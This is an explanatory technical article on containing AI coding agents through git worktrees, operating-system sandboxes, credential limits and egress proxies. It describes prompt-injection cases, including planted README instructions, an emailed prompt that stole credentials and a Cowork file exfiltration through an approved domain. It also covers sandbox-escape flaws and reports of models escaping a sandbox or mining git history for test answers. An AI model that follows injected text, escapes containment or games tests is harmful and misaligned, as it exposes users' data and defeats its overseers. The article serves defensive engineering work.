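# Layered containment for AI agents: worktrees, sandboxes, tool limits, output quarantine and kill switches

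## What is containment meant to limit when an AI agent can act?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is done. Containment means setting limits, from outside the model, on what the agent can read, change, send or destroy. Most containment methods come from computer security, where engineers have long had to run programs they did not trust. These methods now matter for AI because companies let agents run commands on real machines, often several agents at a time.

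### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces only text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, describes a coding agent as a harness that extends a model with tools it can call. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, explains the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "list the files in this directory". The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, and a single request can take hundreds of calls.

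The model never accesses a disk or network directly. Every action it takes goes through the harness and then the operating system, and an engineer can set limits at either point.

Coding agents need wide access to do their work. *How Claude Code works* describes how Anthropic's coding agent, which is built on its Claude models, might fix failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. To run tests, it needs a shell, the program that executes typed commands. To edit files, it needs permission to write to them. The tests usually depend on libraries that must be downloaded from a package registry, a public server of ready-made code, which requires network access. Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the terminal, including package managers and git, which records a project's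 versions. Without this access, the model could only suggest edits for a person to paste in.

One of the tools may start further agents. The agent that divides a task, starts others and receives their results is the orchestrator, and each agent it starts is a worker (products often say "subagent"). Anthropic documents that in Claude Code, the orchestrator writes the worker's task prompt. The worker has its own context window (the text its model can process at one time), normally runs in the background and returns only a summary. In OpenAI's example for Codex, the user asks for one agent for each of six points in a code review, and a summary once they have all finished. According to more recent OpenAI documentation, instructions stored with a project can also trigger delegation, so a user may get a swarm (several agents running at once on related work) without explicitly asking for one.

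Workers inherit most of their access. A Claude Code worker gets most of the orchestrator's tools and its permission settings unless someone configures it otherwise, and a Codex worker runs under the current sandbox policy. This is convenient, but it means a worker with a narrow job often starts with broad powers.

### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do, which it calls the blast radius. The blast radius covers everything a failing agent could read, change, send or destroy before anyone stopped it. The account reports that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius has grown because people give more capable agents more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access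 to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

The risk from an agent depends on how much damage each failure can do, as well as on how often it fails. Suppose an agent fails on one task in 1,000 and each failure costs $1,000, so the average loss is $1 a task. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable but gets enough access that a failure costs $100,000, the average loss rises to $10 a task. The failure rate is also an estimate, and a new model or a new attack can suddenly make it wrong. A limit on damage depends much less on that estimate. For example, Anthropic's engineers point out that an agent cannot leak a credential that never enters its environment, whatever the cause of the failure.

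They sort those causes into three groups.

- User misuse covers malice and carelessness alike, for example a person who tells the agent to bypass a safety check because the check is annoying.
- Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* recounts a case from the company's incident log in which a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel lines of work in git) and the agent issued a delete for branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local ones.
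- Outside attackers work through the material and services that an agent uses. A connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a project's README file in which a stranger has planted instructions.

The README case is a prompt injection, in which text that reaches an agent as data, or as a borrowed request, makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Such attacks are possible because the model receives instructions and data together. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used general-purpose agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. In a borrowed request, a legitimate user passes on the attacker's instructions. For example, in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that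 included a theft of credentials among routine set-up steps, and the colleague ran it. This case falls between two of the three groups, because an attacker wrote the instruction and a legitimate user gave it to the agent. That hardly matters for containment, since a limit on what the agent can reach applies to all three.

Anthropic's engineers write that weaker models make more obvious errors, while stronger ones make fewer errors but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's git history for the answers to a coding test. The auto mode article attributes the incidents in its log to overeagerness and says that the company did not at that time see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. An overeager agent is still dangerous if it can reach a production database.

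### Supervising actions and limiting what is possible

Supervision and containment are broadly the two ways to limit the damage an agent can do. Under supervision, a person or an automated check reviews each action before it runs. Under containment, someone decides in advance what the agent can reach, and the agent works freely inside that boundary.

Claude Code initially relied on user supervision. The agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic's usage data then showed that users approved about 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

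A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

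The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for an automated replacement, so I would not put much weight on the exact percentage for developers working on their own systems. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss. It is what one would expect from approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Users do say no when the question is worth reading. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions.

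Several workers make this worse, because their requests all go to the same person. If eight workers raise seven prompts each, that person faces 56, which is in the range where the testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty. In Claude Code, a lasting answer to one background worker's prompt, such as permission for the rest of the session, applies to the whole session. Containment removes many of the prompts, so the person can look carefully at the few that remain. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts with a sandbox in internal use.

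### Rules the agent reads and rules it cannot change

A limit is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. Suppose a project's instruction file contains a rule against touching the production database. The agent will probably comply, but the rule is only text in its context. Pirch and colleagues class such text as suggestion rather than enforcement, because later text can override it. The rule can also be lost when a long conversation fills the context window, because Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on.

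The harness can enforce a rule instead. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code harness applies the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt change what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows. If a rule denies a worker a tool, instructions planted in a README can't override that rule.

In computer security, the component that enforces limits has long been called a reference monitor. Stanford University's *Isolation*, a security course lecture that lists AI agents among the kinds of untrusted code people need to run, gives two requirements for it. The monitor must check every request, and the program it monitors must not be able to tamper with it. An instruction in a prompt meets neither requirement. A harness rule comes closer, but the harness checks a shell command only before it starts and does not check what the programs launched by that command do. Limiting those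 programs requires a boundary in the operating system.

The usual guide to what the monitor should allow is least privilege, the principle that each component gets only the access its job requires. Pirch and colleagues give the examples of a weather tool, which does not need access to private email, and a summarising tool, which should not send unauthorised network requests. Anthropic's engineers note that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to the production system. Least privilege takes a lot of work to apply because someone has to work out in advance what each job needs, and if nobody does, the agent runs with inherited permissions. The Stanford lecture counts writing that policy among the hardest parts of sandboxing.

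### Eight workers and one credential

A hypothetical case makes the layers easier to compare. An orchestrator has eight public bug reports about one repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history. It starts eight workers and gives each one bug to fix. Each worker reads 100 untrusted documents, made up of the bug report, its comments, linked web pages and documentation for third-party libraries. The workers can reach a package registry because the tests need it. The machine also holds one deployment credential, a secret key that lets anyone who has it release a new version of the product.

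The comparison is a single agent that does all eight jobs on the same machine, with the same 800 documents to read in total and the same deployment credential stored there. Because the amount of hostile text and the value of the credential are the same in both cases, any extra damage the swarm can do must come from another difference, such as how many agents act at once or what they can pass to one another. None of the bug fixes in the example requires the credential, but the orchestrator and all eight workers may be able to read it unless someone has blocked their access.

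Engineers can place these layers around the workers:

- A worktree gives each worker its own working directory and branch on top of the shared repository.
- An operating-system sandbox limits which files a worker's processes can read or write and which network destinations they can contact.
- Tool and credential limits determine which actions the harness will perform for a worker and which secrets the worker can use.
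- An injection detector inspects text before it enters a worker's context and flags likely attacks, and some products add a classifier that checks the worker's actions.
- Output quarantine treats a worker's results as untrusted until a check has cleared them or software has reduced them to a safe form.
- A recursion ban prevents workers from starting further agents, and budgets cap how long they run or how much they spend.
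- A kill switch ends an agent from outside, without its cooperation, along with its processes and its access.

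## What does a separate git worktree isolate, and what do workers still share?

If all eight workers edit the same folder, they can ruin each other's work even without an attacker. Worktrees, an ordinary git feature, address this problem. Git's manual gives the example of a programmer who is halfway through a messy rewrite when the boss demands an urgent fix. The programmer makes the fix in a second folder, deletes that folder and returns to the rewrite. Several coding agents now use worktrees to give each worker its own folder.

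### How workers lose edits in one folder

Suppose workers 1 and 2 both need to change parser.py, and both read it at 10:00. Worker 1 saves a fix at 10:02. At 10:03, worker 2 overwrites that fix with its own version, which it based on the text it read at 10:00. This can happen without either worker getting an error message. A harness can catch the simplest case by checking whether a file has changed since the agent last read it, but that doesn't help when a shell command rewrites the file.

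Sharing a folder can also make test results misleading. If worker 1 has half-finished code in the folder when worker 2 runs the test suite, worker 2 may see failures unrelated to its bug and try to repair code that worker 1 is still writing. Nous Research's *Git Worktrees*, part of the documentation for the Hermes agent, adds that when several agents share a folder, it becomes hard to tell which change belongs to which experiment.

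With separate worktrees, each worker edits its own copy of parser.py and commits the changes to its own branch. When someone merges the two branches, git combines changes to different parts of the file, but stops and reports a conflict if both workers changed the same lines. Git compares only text, so if worker 1 renames a function and worker 2 adds a call to the old name in another file, git will merge both changes without a warning. Only a test of the merged code is likely to show the problem.

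Separate branches also make review easier, because the reviewer can see one worker's changes without the other seven workers' edits mixed in. If the work is bad, the reviewer can discard that branch and keep the rest.

### One .git directory for all the workers

Git keeps a project's history in a directory named .git. The history is stored as objects, which include saved file contents and commits (recorded versions of the project). A ref is a name that points to a commit, and a branch is a ref that moves forward with each new commit. HEAD records which branch or commit a working folder is on, and the index holds the changes that will go into the next commit. The .git directory also has a configuration file and a folder of hooks, scripts that git runs automatically at certain points, such as before a commit.

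A worktree has its own HEAD and index but shares most other Git data with the main repository. Instead of a full .git directory, it has a small text file, also named .git, that points to a private folder inside the main repository. According to Git's description of the repository layout, Git reads HEAD and the index from that folder, and reads objects, configuration, hooks and nearly all refs from the main repository's .git directory. Git ignores any hooks folder placed in the private folder.

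When worker 3 commits, git writes new objects to the common store and moves a ref that all the workers can see. Worker 5 can read that commit immediately with an ordinary git command, and the orchestrator can merge eight branches without copying anything between repositories. But this also gives the workers a shared channel, meaning something that one agent can write and another can read, whether or not anyone intended it for communication. Worker 3 could pass hostile text to worker 5 in a commit message.

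By default, Git refuses to check out the same branch in two worktrees. OpenAI's *Worktrees* explains that a branch is a single movable pointer, so commits could get lost if two worktrees both moved it. Codex initially avoids this conflict by starting each worktree on a commit with no branch, and the user can create a branch later. Git's rule only limits where a branch can be checked out, and a force option overrides it. Any process that can write to the shared refs can still move or delete another worker's branch.

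### Claude Code's four checks

To the operating system, a worktree is just a folder, and a program running inside it can write to any other folder that the user can write to. Claude Code therefore adds checks of its own to keep an agent in its worktree. They mainly protect the main checkout, which is the working copy that the repository started with. Anthropic documents four:

- Claude Code blocks its own file-editing tools from changing a file in the main checkout.
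- It blocks a shell command whose working directory is the main checkout, or whose working directory it cannot confirm is outside it.
- It blocks a command that points git at the main checkout, for example through an option or an environment variable.
- It blocks a command when it cannot tell from the text whether any git operation in it will stay inside the worktree, as when the command computes the name of a program while it runs. Users cannot turn this check off.

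The same rules cover every worker that an isolated session starts. When Claude Code refuses a command, the agent gets an error message with a way to proceed, such as splitting a complicated command into plain ones. Claude Code runs only the working-directory check on commands for PowerShell, the Windows shell.

All four checks rely on information Claude Code has before the command starts: the path of an edit, the directory, and the text of the command. Anthropic states that none of them tracks which files a shell command writes. A copy command that puts a file in the main checkout therefore passes all four, and Claude Code then applies any permission rules and sandbox the user has set up, as it would for any other shell command. A worker can also write to the main checkout by accident. If worker 4 runs a test suite that regenerates its reference files at a fixed location there, the command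 contains only the name of the test program, so the checks don't block it.

The checks are still useful because they cover a coding agent's editing tools and its use of git, where most accidental damage probably occurs. Claude Code also examines a folder's git data before accepting the folder as a worktree. It refuses the folder if that data leads back to the main checkout, because an ordinary git reset in that folder would erase uncommitted work in the main checkout.

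Worktrees are less protected from each other. An agent in one worktree can switch directly to another in Claude Code's default worktree folder, but Claude Code asks the user for approval if the target is outside that folder. This is reasonable for a feature that organises work, but too weak to isolate untrusted programs from each other.

### Approvals, accounts and networks

Workers can also share permission rules saved by the harness. When a user answers a request to run a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves the rule in the main checkout. According to Anthropic, the rule applies in every worktree of that repository and remains after the original worktree is removed. (On Windows, and in a few other cases, it stays with the one worktree.) If the user gives that answer when worker 2 needs to run a database script for its bug, worker 6, which has just read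 a hostile comment in a bug report, can run the same script without a prompt.

Plugins installed for the project also load in all its worktrees. If a worktree has no folder of its own for skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs), Claude Code loads the main checkout's. This saves set-up time, but one bad plugin or skill reaches all eight workers. However, a worker in its own worktree starts with the instruction files from the orchestrator's conversation, not those on the worktree's branch, so a stranger who edits the branch's instruction file does not control the worker's starting instructions.

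The workers also share the computer itself. All eight normally run under the same user account, with the same home directory, where developers often keep access keys. A worktree does not hide any of these files. Even Anthropic's default sandbox for shell commands, which limits writing to the working directory, allows reading across almost the whole computer. The workers also use the same network connection and remote repository. A worktree would not have helped in Anthropic's branch clean-up incident, because the agent's delete command targeted the remote server.

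Workers in separate worktrees can also conflict over services on the machine, such as when two test suites use the same local database or listen on the same network port. OpenAI suggests moving a task back to the main checkout when a developer can run only one instance of an application.

### How worktrees can multiply secrets

A new worktree contains only the files git tracks. Projects usually keep passwords and keys in a file such as .env and list it in .gitignore so nobody commits it by mistake. The file is therefore missing from a new worktree, and tests may fail without it.

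Claude Code's remedy is a file called .worktreeinclude, where the user lists patterns for ignored files. Each time Claude Code creates a worktree with git, including one for a worker, it copies in every git-ignored file that matches a pattern. Anthropic's example copies two environment files and a file of secrets.

In the eight-worker example, suppose the deployment credential is in .env and the project has such a list. There are now nine copies of the credential. The eight new copies give no more power than the original, which a worker without a sandbox could have read anyway. But the copies can undo a later layer of protection. An administrator might configure a sandbox so that each worker can read only its own worktree. That would put the original .env out of reach, but each worker could still read the copy in its worktree.

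The copies can also outlast the job. Claude Code keeps worktrees that have unfinished changes and doesn't clean up after non-interactive runs (those started by a script), so someone has to remove those worktrees by hand. Hermes deletes ignored files along with the worktree and leaves them, and any secrets they contain, out of its archive of unfinished work. A safer use of .worktreeinclude is to list only files with test passwords that are useless outside the developer's machine.

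### How a checkout can carry commands

Some files in a source code repository can make other programs run commands. Claude Code has its own hooks, separate from git's, which are commands that the harness runs at set points in a session. A project can define these hooks in a settings file stored in the repository. It can also list MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Anyone who clones the project, or checks out a stranger's branch to review it, gets these files.

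Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it acts on such settings. Several vulnerability reports from 2025 and 2026 describe cases where that question came too late or never appeared. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reports that Claude Code could execute a project's code before the user accepted the prompt. Anthropic describes the most direct case, in which the program read project settings during start-up, before asking the trust question, and ran a hook it found there. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe the problem in hooks, MCP servers and environment variables, and report that a malicious project could run commands and steal the user's Anthropic API key.

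Two later reports concern whether Claude Code shows the prompt at all. According to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Claude Code read its permission mode from the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt, so a repository could turn the prompt off. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) involves worktrees directly. Claude Code checked whether the user already trusted a project by relying on a git file that links a worktree to its main repository, but it did not verify the file's contents. A malicious repository could pass itself off as part of a trusted one if the attacker knew or guessed the location of a folder the victim had trusted.

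In each case, Claude Code used material from a repository before checking whether the repository was trusted. Anthropic has fixed all of these flaws. Where code ran too early, the fix was to make Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before it reads or executes project settings. Delaying the reading matters as much as delaying the execution, because the permission-mode flaw caused harm before any project code had run.

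The prompt helps only if a person is there to answer it. Non-interactive runs skip the trust check, even when they create a worktree. Whoever writes a script that starts workers this way decides to trust every branch the script will open, possibly months before anyone has written their code.

A worker may also be able to write the repository's hooks and configuration file, which the git commands of other workers on the same machine will use. A stranger cannot deliver these files through a clone, because cloning does not copy them. The configuration can define a filter, a shell command that git runs on files as it checks them out. If worker 3 follows a hostile instruction and adds a filter, the command may run later, when the orchestrator creates a worktree for worker 9. It may then run with the orchestrator's access and outside worker 3's sandbox.

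Claude Code used to run the repository's own filters whenever it created a worktree. It now skips them because, according to Anthropic, anything able to write to the repository, including Claude, could have put one there. Hermes goes further, according to Nous Research's documentation, by turning off the repository's hooks, its filters and a setting that can name a program for detecting changed files. It does this both for worktrees that users request and for those it creates for workers. A small drawback of this protection is that projects using Git LFS, an extension for storing large files, may get short placeholder files in the worktree until someone downloads the real ones.

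Shipped products have had such flaws. PolicyLayer's *Cursor Sandbox Escape via Git Hooks*, a page from a security vendor, reports that versions of the coding tool Cursor before 2.5 let the agent write to the git hooks folder, so a routine git operation could later run the agent's script outside the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code's worktree feature handled worktree names and locations, which let code run outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163.

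Sandboxes can close much of this gap by blocking writes to parts of .git. Anthropic's sandbox runtime denies writes to the project's hooks folder and, unless the user allows it, to the git configuration. OpenAI lists .git as a protected path in Codex's default sandbox. But committing adds objects and moves a ref, so a sandbox that permits commits must leave part of the shared directory writable.

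### A clone or a container instead

A full clone gives a worker its own objects, refs, configuration and hooks, so worker 3 can no longer alter worker 5's git settings merely by changing its own. It also requires a second copy of the history and an extra step to bring the finished branch back. Worktrees share one copy of the history, but each still needs its own project files, installed libraries and build caches, which can limit the disk space saved. By default, Codex keeps only the 15 most recent worktrees it manages, to save disk space. Clones on one machine still share the user account, home directory and network, and a worker that knows the path to another clone can write to it.

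Programs in a container can access only the files that someone has put inside it or mounted from outside. If each worker has a container with its own clone, an ordinary shell command in one cannot reach another worker's files or the developer's home directory. The agent program should also run inside the container. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's hooks and local MCP servers otherwise run with the user's full access, even when its shell commands are sandboxed.

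Combining a container with a worktree can easily undo this separation. A worktree's .git file points to the main repository, so git will not work in a container that holds only the worktree folder. Mounting the main repository in the container as well fixes this, but it also brings back the shared configuration, hooks and refs. Using a separate clone instead of a worktree avoids the problem.

A worktree prevents collisions and makes review easier, but it is not a security boundary. The three arrangements compare as follows for the eight workers.

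| Possible harm | Separate worktrees | Separate clones, same account | Separate containers, each with a clone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two workers overwrite each other's edits to a file | Removed for edits in their own folders | Removed for edits in their own folders | Removed |
| One worker's unfinished code breaks another's tests | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| A shell command changes another worker's files | Remains | Remains | Removed, unless the containers share a folder |
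| A worker alters git hooks, configuration or branches that others use | Remains | Reduced, since a worker must write to another clone's path | Removed, unless the containers share a repository |
| A worker reads the deployment credential | Remains | Remains | Removed if the credential stays outside |
| A worker sends data out or damages the remote repository | Remains | Remains | Depends on network rules and credentials |

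Worktrees can still be useful inside a container. If all eight workers share one container, separate worktrees keep them from overwriting each other's edits, while the container protects the developer's home directory. This is reasonable if the main worry is damage to the developer's machine. But the workers still share one .git directory, so it is a poor arrangement if a single hostile bug report might cause one worker to attack the other seven.

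## What does an operating-system sandbox enforce on files and network traffic?

Claude Code's worktree checks end once a command starts. An operating-system sandbox restricts the programs that the command launches while they run, even if the command looked harmless beforehand.

### One command through the sandbox

Suppose worker 3 needs JavaScript libraries for its tests and submits npm install, the usual command for downloading them. The harness first checks its permission rules. If they allow the command, the harness starts a small sandboxing program with the rules for file and network access, and that program starts npm.

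The kernel, the core of the operating system, then enforces the file rules. A program can open a file only through a system call, which the kernel checks before granting access. npm can write a library into worker 3's worktree, but it gets an error if it tries to change a settings file in the developer's home directory.

npm may start many more programs, because a library can include a script that runs during installation, and worker 3 has probably not read any of those scripts. Every new process inherits the limits of the process that started it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* names git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit them in Codex.

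In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a local connection to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. The proxy checks each requested hostname against an egress allowlist, the list of network destinations that a sandboxed process may contact. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, that list starts empty, and Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain. For example, once the user has approved the package registry, npm can download libraries from it. If an installation script then tries to contact a server that isn't on the list, Claude Code asks the user again, or the proxy blocks the request if an administrator has turned off these prompts.

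### The mechanisms in Linux and macOS

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex build their sandboxes with bubblewrap, a program that starts a command inside new namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of one kind of resource, such as the file tree or the network. Bubblewrap can give worker 3 a file tree in which its worktree is writable, the system folders are read-only and a folder of keys is missing. A new network namespace has no outside connection, so the harness has to supply the route to the proxy.

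macOS does the same job with Seatbelt, which keeps the process's ordinary view of the disk and checks its operations against a profile of rules. The difference can matter in practice. Anthropic also offers a standalone sandbox runtime, which uses the same mechanisms to wrap a whole program, and which blocks writes to a project's git hooks. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, so the protection extends to a repository that the agent clones halfway through a session. On Linux, it draws up its list of blocked paths at launch, and Anthropic warns that the list does not cover anything the session creates later.

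Two more Linux tools, Landlock and seccomp, need no administrator rights. Landlock lets a program give up access for itself and its future child processes, for example to every folder outside a worktree or to every network port except one. Seccomp filters system calls and can block a whole kind of call. A basic seccomp filter can check the type of call and some numbers passed with it, but not the file name the call refers to, so it is poorly suited to protecting particular folders.

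*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp in a sandbox for the commands that agents run. Landlock and a basic seccomp filter enforce every rule that the user can fix in advance. When a decision depends on details that exist only at run time, such as the address a program wants to contact, the kernel pauses the call and passes it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks its copy and makes the connection itself, so the sandboxed program cannot swap the address after the check. Sandlock refuses any operation that it cannot check safely.

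Wang and Zheng ran ten tests of their rules, and in each one the rules allowed or denied access as the policy required. The tests confirm that the rules work in ordinary use, but they are weak evidence that the rules would stop a determined attacker. They covered only simple actions, such as reading a file inside or outside the permitted folders, and the sandbox's developers chose the tests.

### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

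Claude Code's default sandbox leaves most of the disk readable, so commands can open the folders where developers usually keep cloud and SSH keys. Unless the user denies access to those folders, only the network limit stops a command from sending the keys off the machine.

In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, Claude sent the contents of a credentials file to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. Blocking either the file read or the outgoing request would have prevented every theft. Anthropic concluded that only such limits could have helped, because the instruction came from the user and contained nothing unusual for a classifier to detect.

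A network limit is still necessary when the keys are hidden, because worker 3 has to read the project's source code to fix it, and that code may also be worth stealing.

If a sandbox blocks network access but lets a worker write anywhere on the disk, the worker can still reach the network, though not immediately. It could change a file that the developer's shell runs at start-up, and the next terminal the developer opened would run the worker's code outside the sandbox, with full network access. A milder form of this risk remains even when the worker can write only to the project, because the project contains scripts. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises users to treat build steps and package-manager hooks as sensitive, since other tools or people may later run them without the sandbox.

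A Unix socket connects programs on the same machine but has a path on disk, much like a file. Docker, which runs containers, listens on one. Anthropic warns that access to this socket effectively gives access to the host, because Docker runs outside the sandbox and carries out the requests it receives. On Linux, Claude Code can block Unix sockets only if an optional seccomp filter is installed.

Most bug fixes need private code, untrusted text and some network access within one task, so it is more practical to ban one of them for part of the task than to ban it permanently, which would stop the work. Wang and Zheng observe that installing libraries requires the network but the tests that follow should run without it. Sandlock lets the harness withdraw network access when the tests begin. Similarly, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex downloads the dependencies in a set-up phase, and the agent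 then works offline unless the user enables internet access.

### Fewer prompts, and the tools outside the sandbox

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The same reduction would leave about nine of the 56 prompts in the eight-worker example, few enough for someone to read properly. The figure does not measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. Prompts fall because Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking and rely on the sandbox boundary instead, which is a good trade only for actions the boundary covers.

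The built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do hooks and MCP servers. The harness's permission rules still apply to the file tools, but an MCP server can read a folder that the sandbox hides from shell commands. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs. Running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime applies the same limits to the file tools, hooks and MCP servers.

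In Claude Code, workers run in the same process as the orchestrator's session and share its sandbox settings, so a domain allowed for worker 2's unusual library is also open to the other seven workers. Their commands also inherit environment variables, the named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. If the deployment credential is among those variables, the commands can read it even when a rule blocks the file it came from.

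Claude Code also lets some commands run outside the sandbox by design. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the request goes through the normal permission rules. Users can also list commands that always run outside, which Anthropic recommends for Docker because it does not work in the sandbox. As of June 2026, an administrator could turn off the retries but could not prevent developers from adding commands to the list.

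### What happens when the sandbox cannot start

A control fails open if its failure leaves everything allowed, and fails closed if its failure blocks the action. Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. As of June 2026, if a required package was missing or the platform was unsupported, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without a sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code refuse to start instead, intended for organisations that require sandboxing.

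A developer at a terminal may notice the warning, but probably nobody will on a server that starts eight workers overnight. Because the workers share one sandbox configuration, one missing package leaves all eight without a sandbox. Such setup problems are common. For example, the default security policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevents bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception.

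Codex has different defaults here. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes them with Codex's other local defaults. The comparison below uses each company's documentation from mid-2026, and the current version for Claude Code's coverage.

| | Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Codex's local sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At first start | Off until the user or an administrator enables it | On in the default permissions mode |
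| Where commands can write | Working directory, and parts of the shared .git directory in a worktree | Workspace and temporary folders, with .git read-only |
| Network | No domains until someone approves or lists them | Off |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Warns and runs the command without it, unless set to refuse | On macOS, refuses to run the command. On Linux, warns if bubblewrap is missing and tries a bundled copy |
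| Outside the boundary | Built-in file tools, MCP servers, hooks | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and computer-use tools |

Codex's stricter defaults make .git read-only, so a worker in a Codex worktree would need approval even to commit its fix. But the writable area normally includes the system's temporary folder, so eight workers in eight worktrees on one machine could leave files for one another there.

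Turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy feature and lists the permitted domains. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a stricter policy for its own use of Codex, which allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Shared kernels, gVisor and virtual machines

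Bubblewrap, Landlock, Seatbelt and ordinary containers all rely on the host's kernel. The kernel accepts hundreds of different system calls, and a bug in how it handles one the sandbox permits might let an attacker escape.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts another kernel in between. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and answers most system calls itself. An attacker has to break it first and then get past the much smaller set of calls that it makes to the host.

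A virtual machine runs its own full kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes complete control of that kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the host. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a virtual machine with most of the simulated hardware removed so that it starts quickly.

| Isolation | What an attacker has to break to reach the host | Approximate start-up time | Main costs |
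| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandlock (Landlock and seccomp) | The host kernel or Sandlock's supervisor | 6 ms | Needs a recent Linux kernel |
| Bubblewrap | The host kernel | 30 ms | Some developer tools fail inside |
| Container (Docker) | The host kernel or the container software | 300 ms | Images to build and update |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host kernel | 200 ms | Slower system calls, and some build tools fail |
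| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hypervisor, usually after the guest kernel | 100 ms | Hardware support, memory, and files to share with the host |

In every row, a configuration mistake can give an attacker access without the need to break the sandbox itself. For example, a container with the home directory mounted inside it exposes that directory even if the kernel has no flaws.

Wang, whose company develops Sandlock, and Zheng are the source of the start-up times. They report measurements only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other times are a rough guide. On their laptop, Docker also slowed a database test to about 76% of its normal speed, while Sandlock had no measurable effect.

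Start-up time matters more when sandboxes start often. If worker 3 runs 500 commands, each in a new container, start-up adds 150 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for bubblewrap. Using one container for the whole job adds only 0.3 seconds. Wang and Zheng are considering the first case, where an agent runs many short commands while a person waits. For eight workers that each run for an hour, start-up time is a poor reason to avoid virtual machines.

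Reliability and convenience are better reasons to avoid a virtual machine. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, originally ran entirely inside one, and any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop out and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault. Virtual machines also hide an agent's activity from a company's security software, and a Linux virtual machine on a Mac can't be used to test a Mac application.

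*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS. Prasakis accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers but does not rank them against Seatbelt, because which is safer depends on the attacks the user expects. The case for SideKernel's security rests on its design, because nobody has yet formally reviewed the code.

### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

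Cowork's virtual machine can access the workspace folder the user selects and very little else on the computer. An egress proxy limits its outbound traffic to destinations on an allowlist. The allowlist has to include api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork cannot work without it.

An outside researcher or group, which Anthropic does not name, reported a way to get files out. In the demonstration, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them through Anthropic's file-storage service with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

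The sandbox had worked as designed. Claude read only files it was allowed to read and contacted only a server it was allowed to contact. The designers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but they had missed that the same address serves every Anthropic customer, so permission to contact it included permission to upload files to anyone's account.

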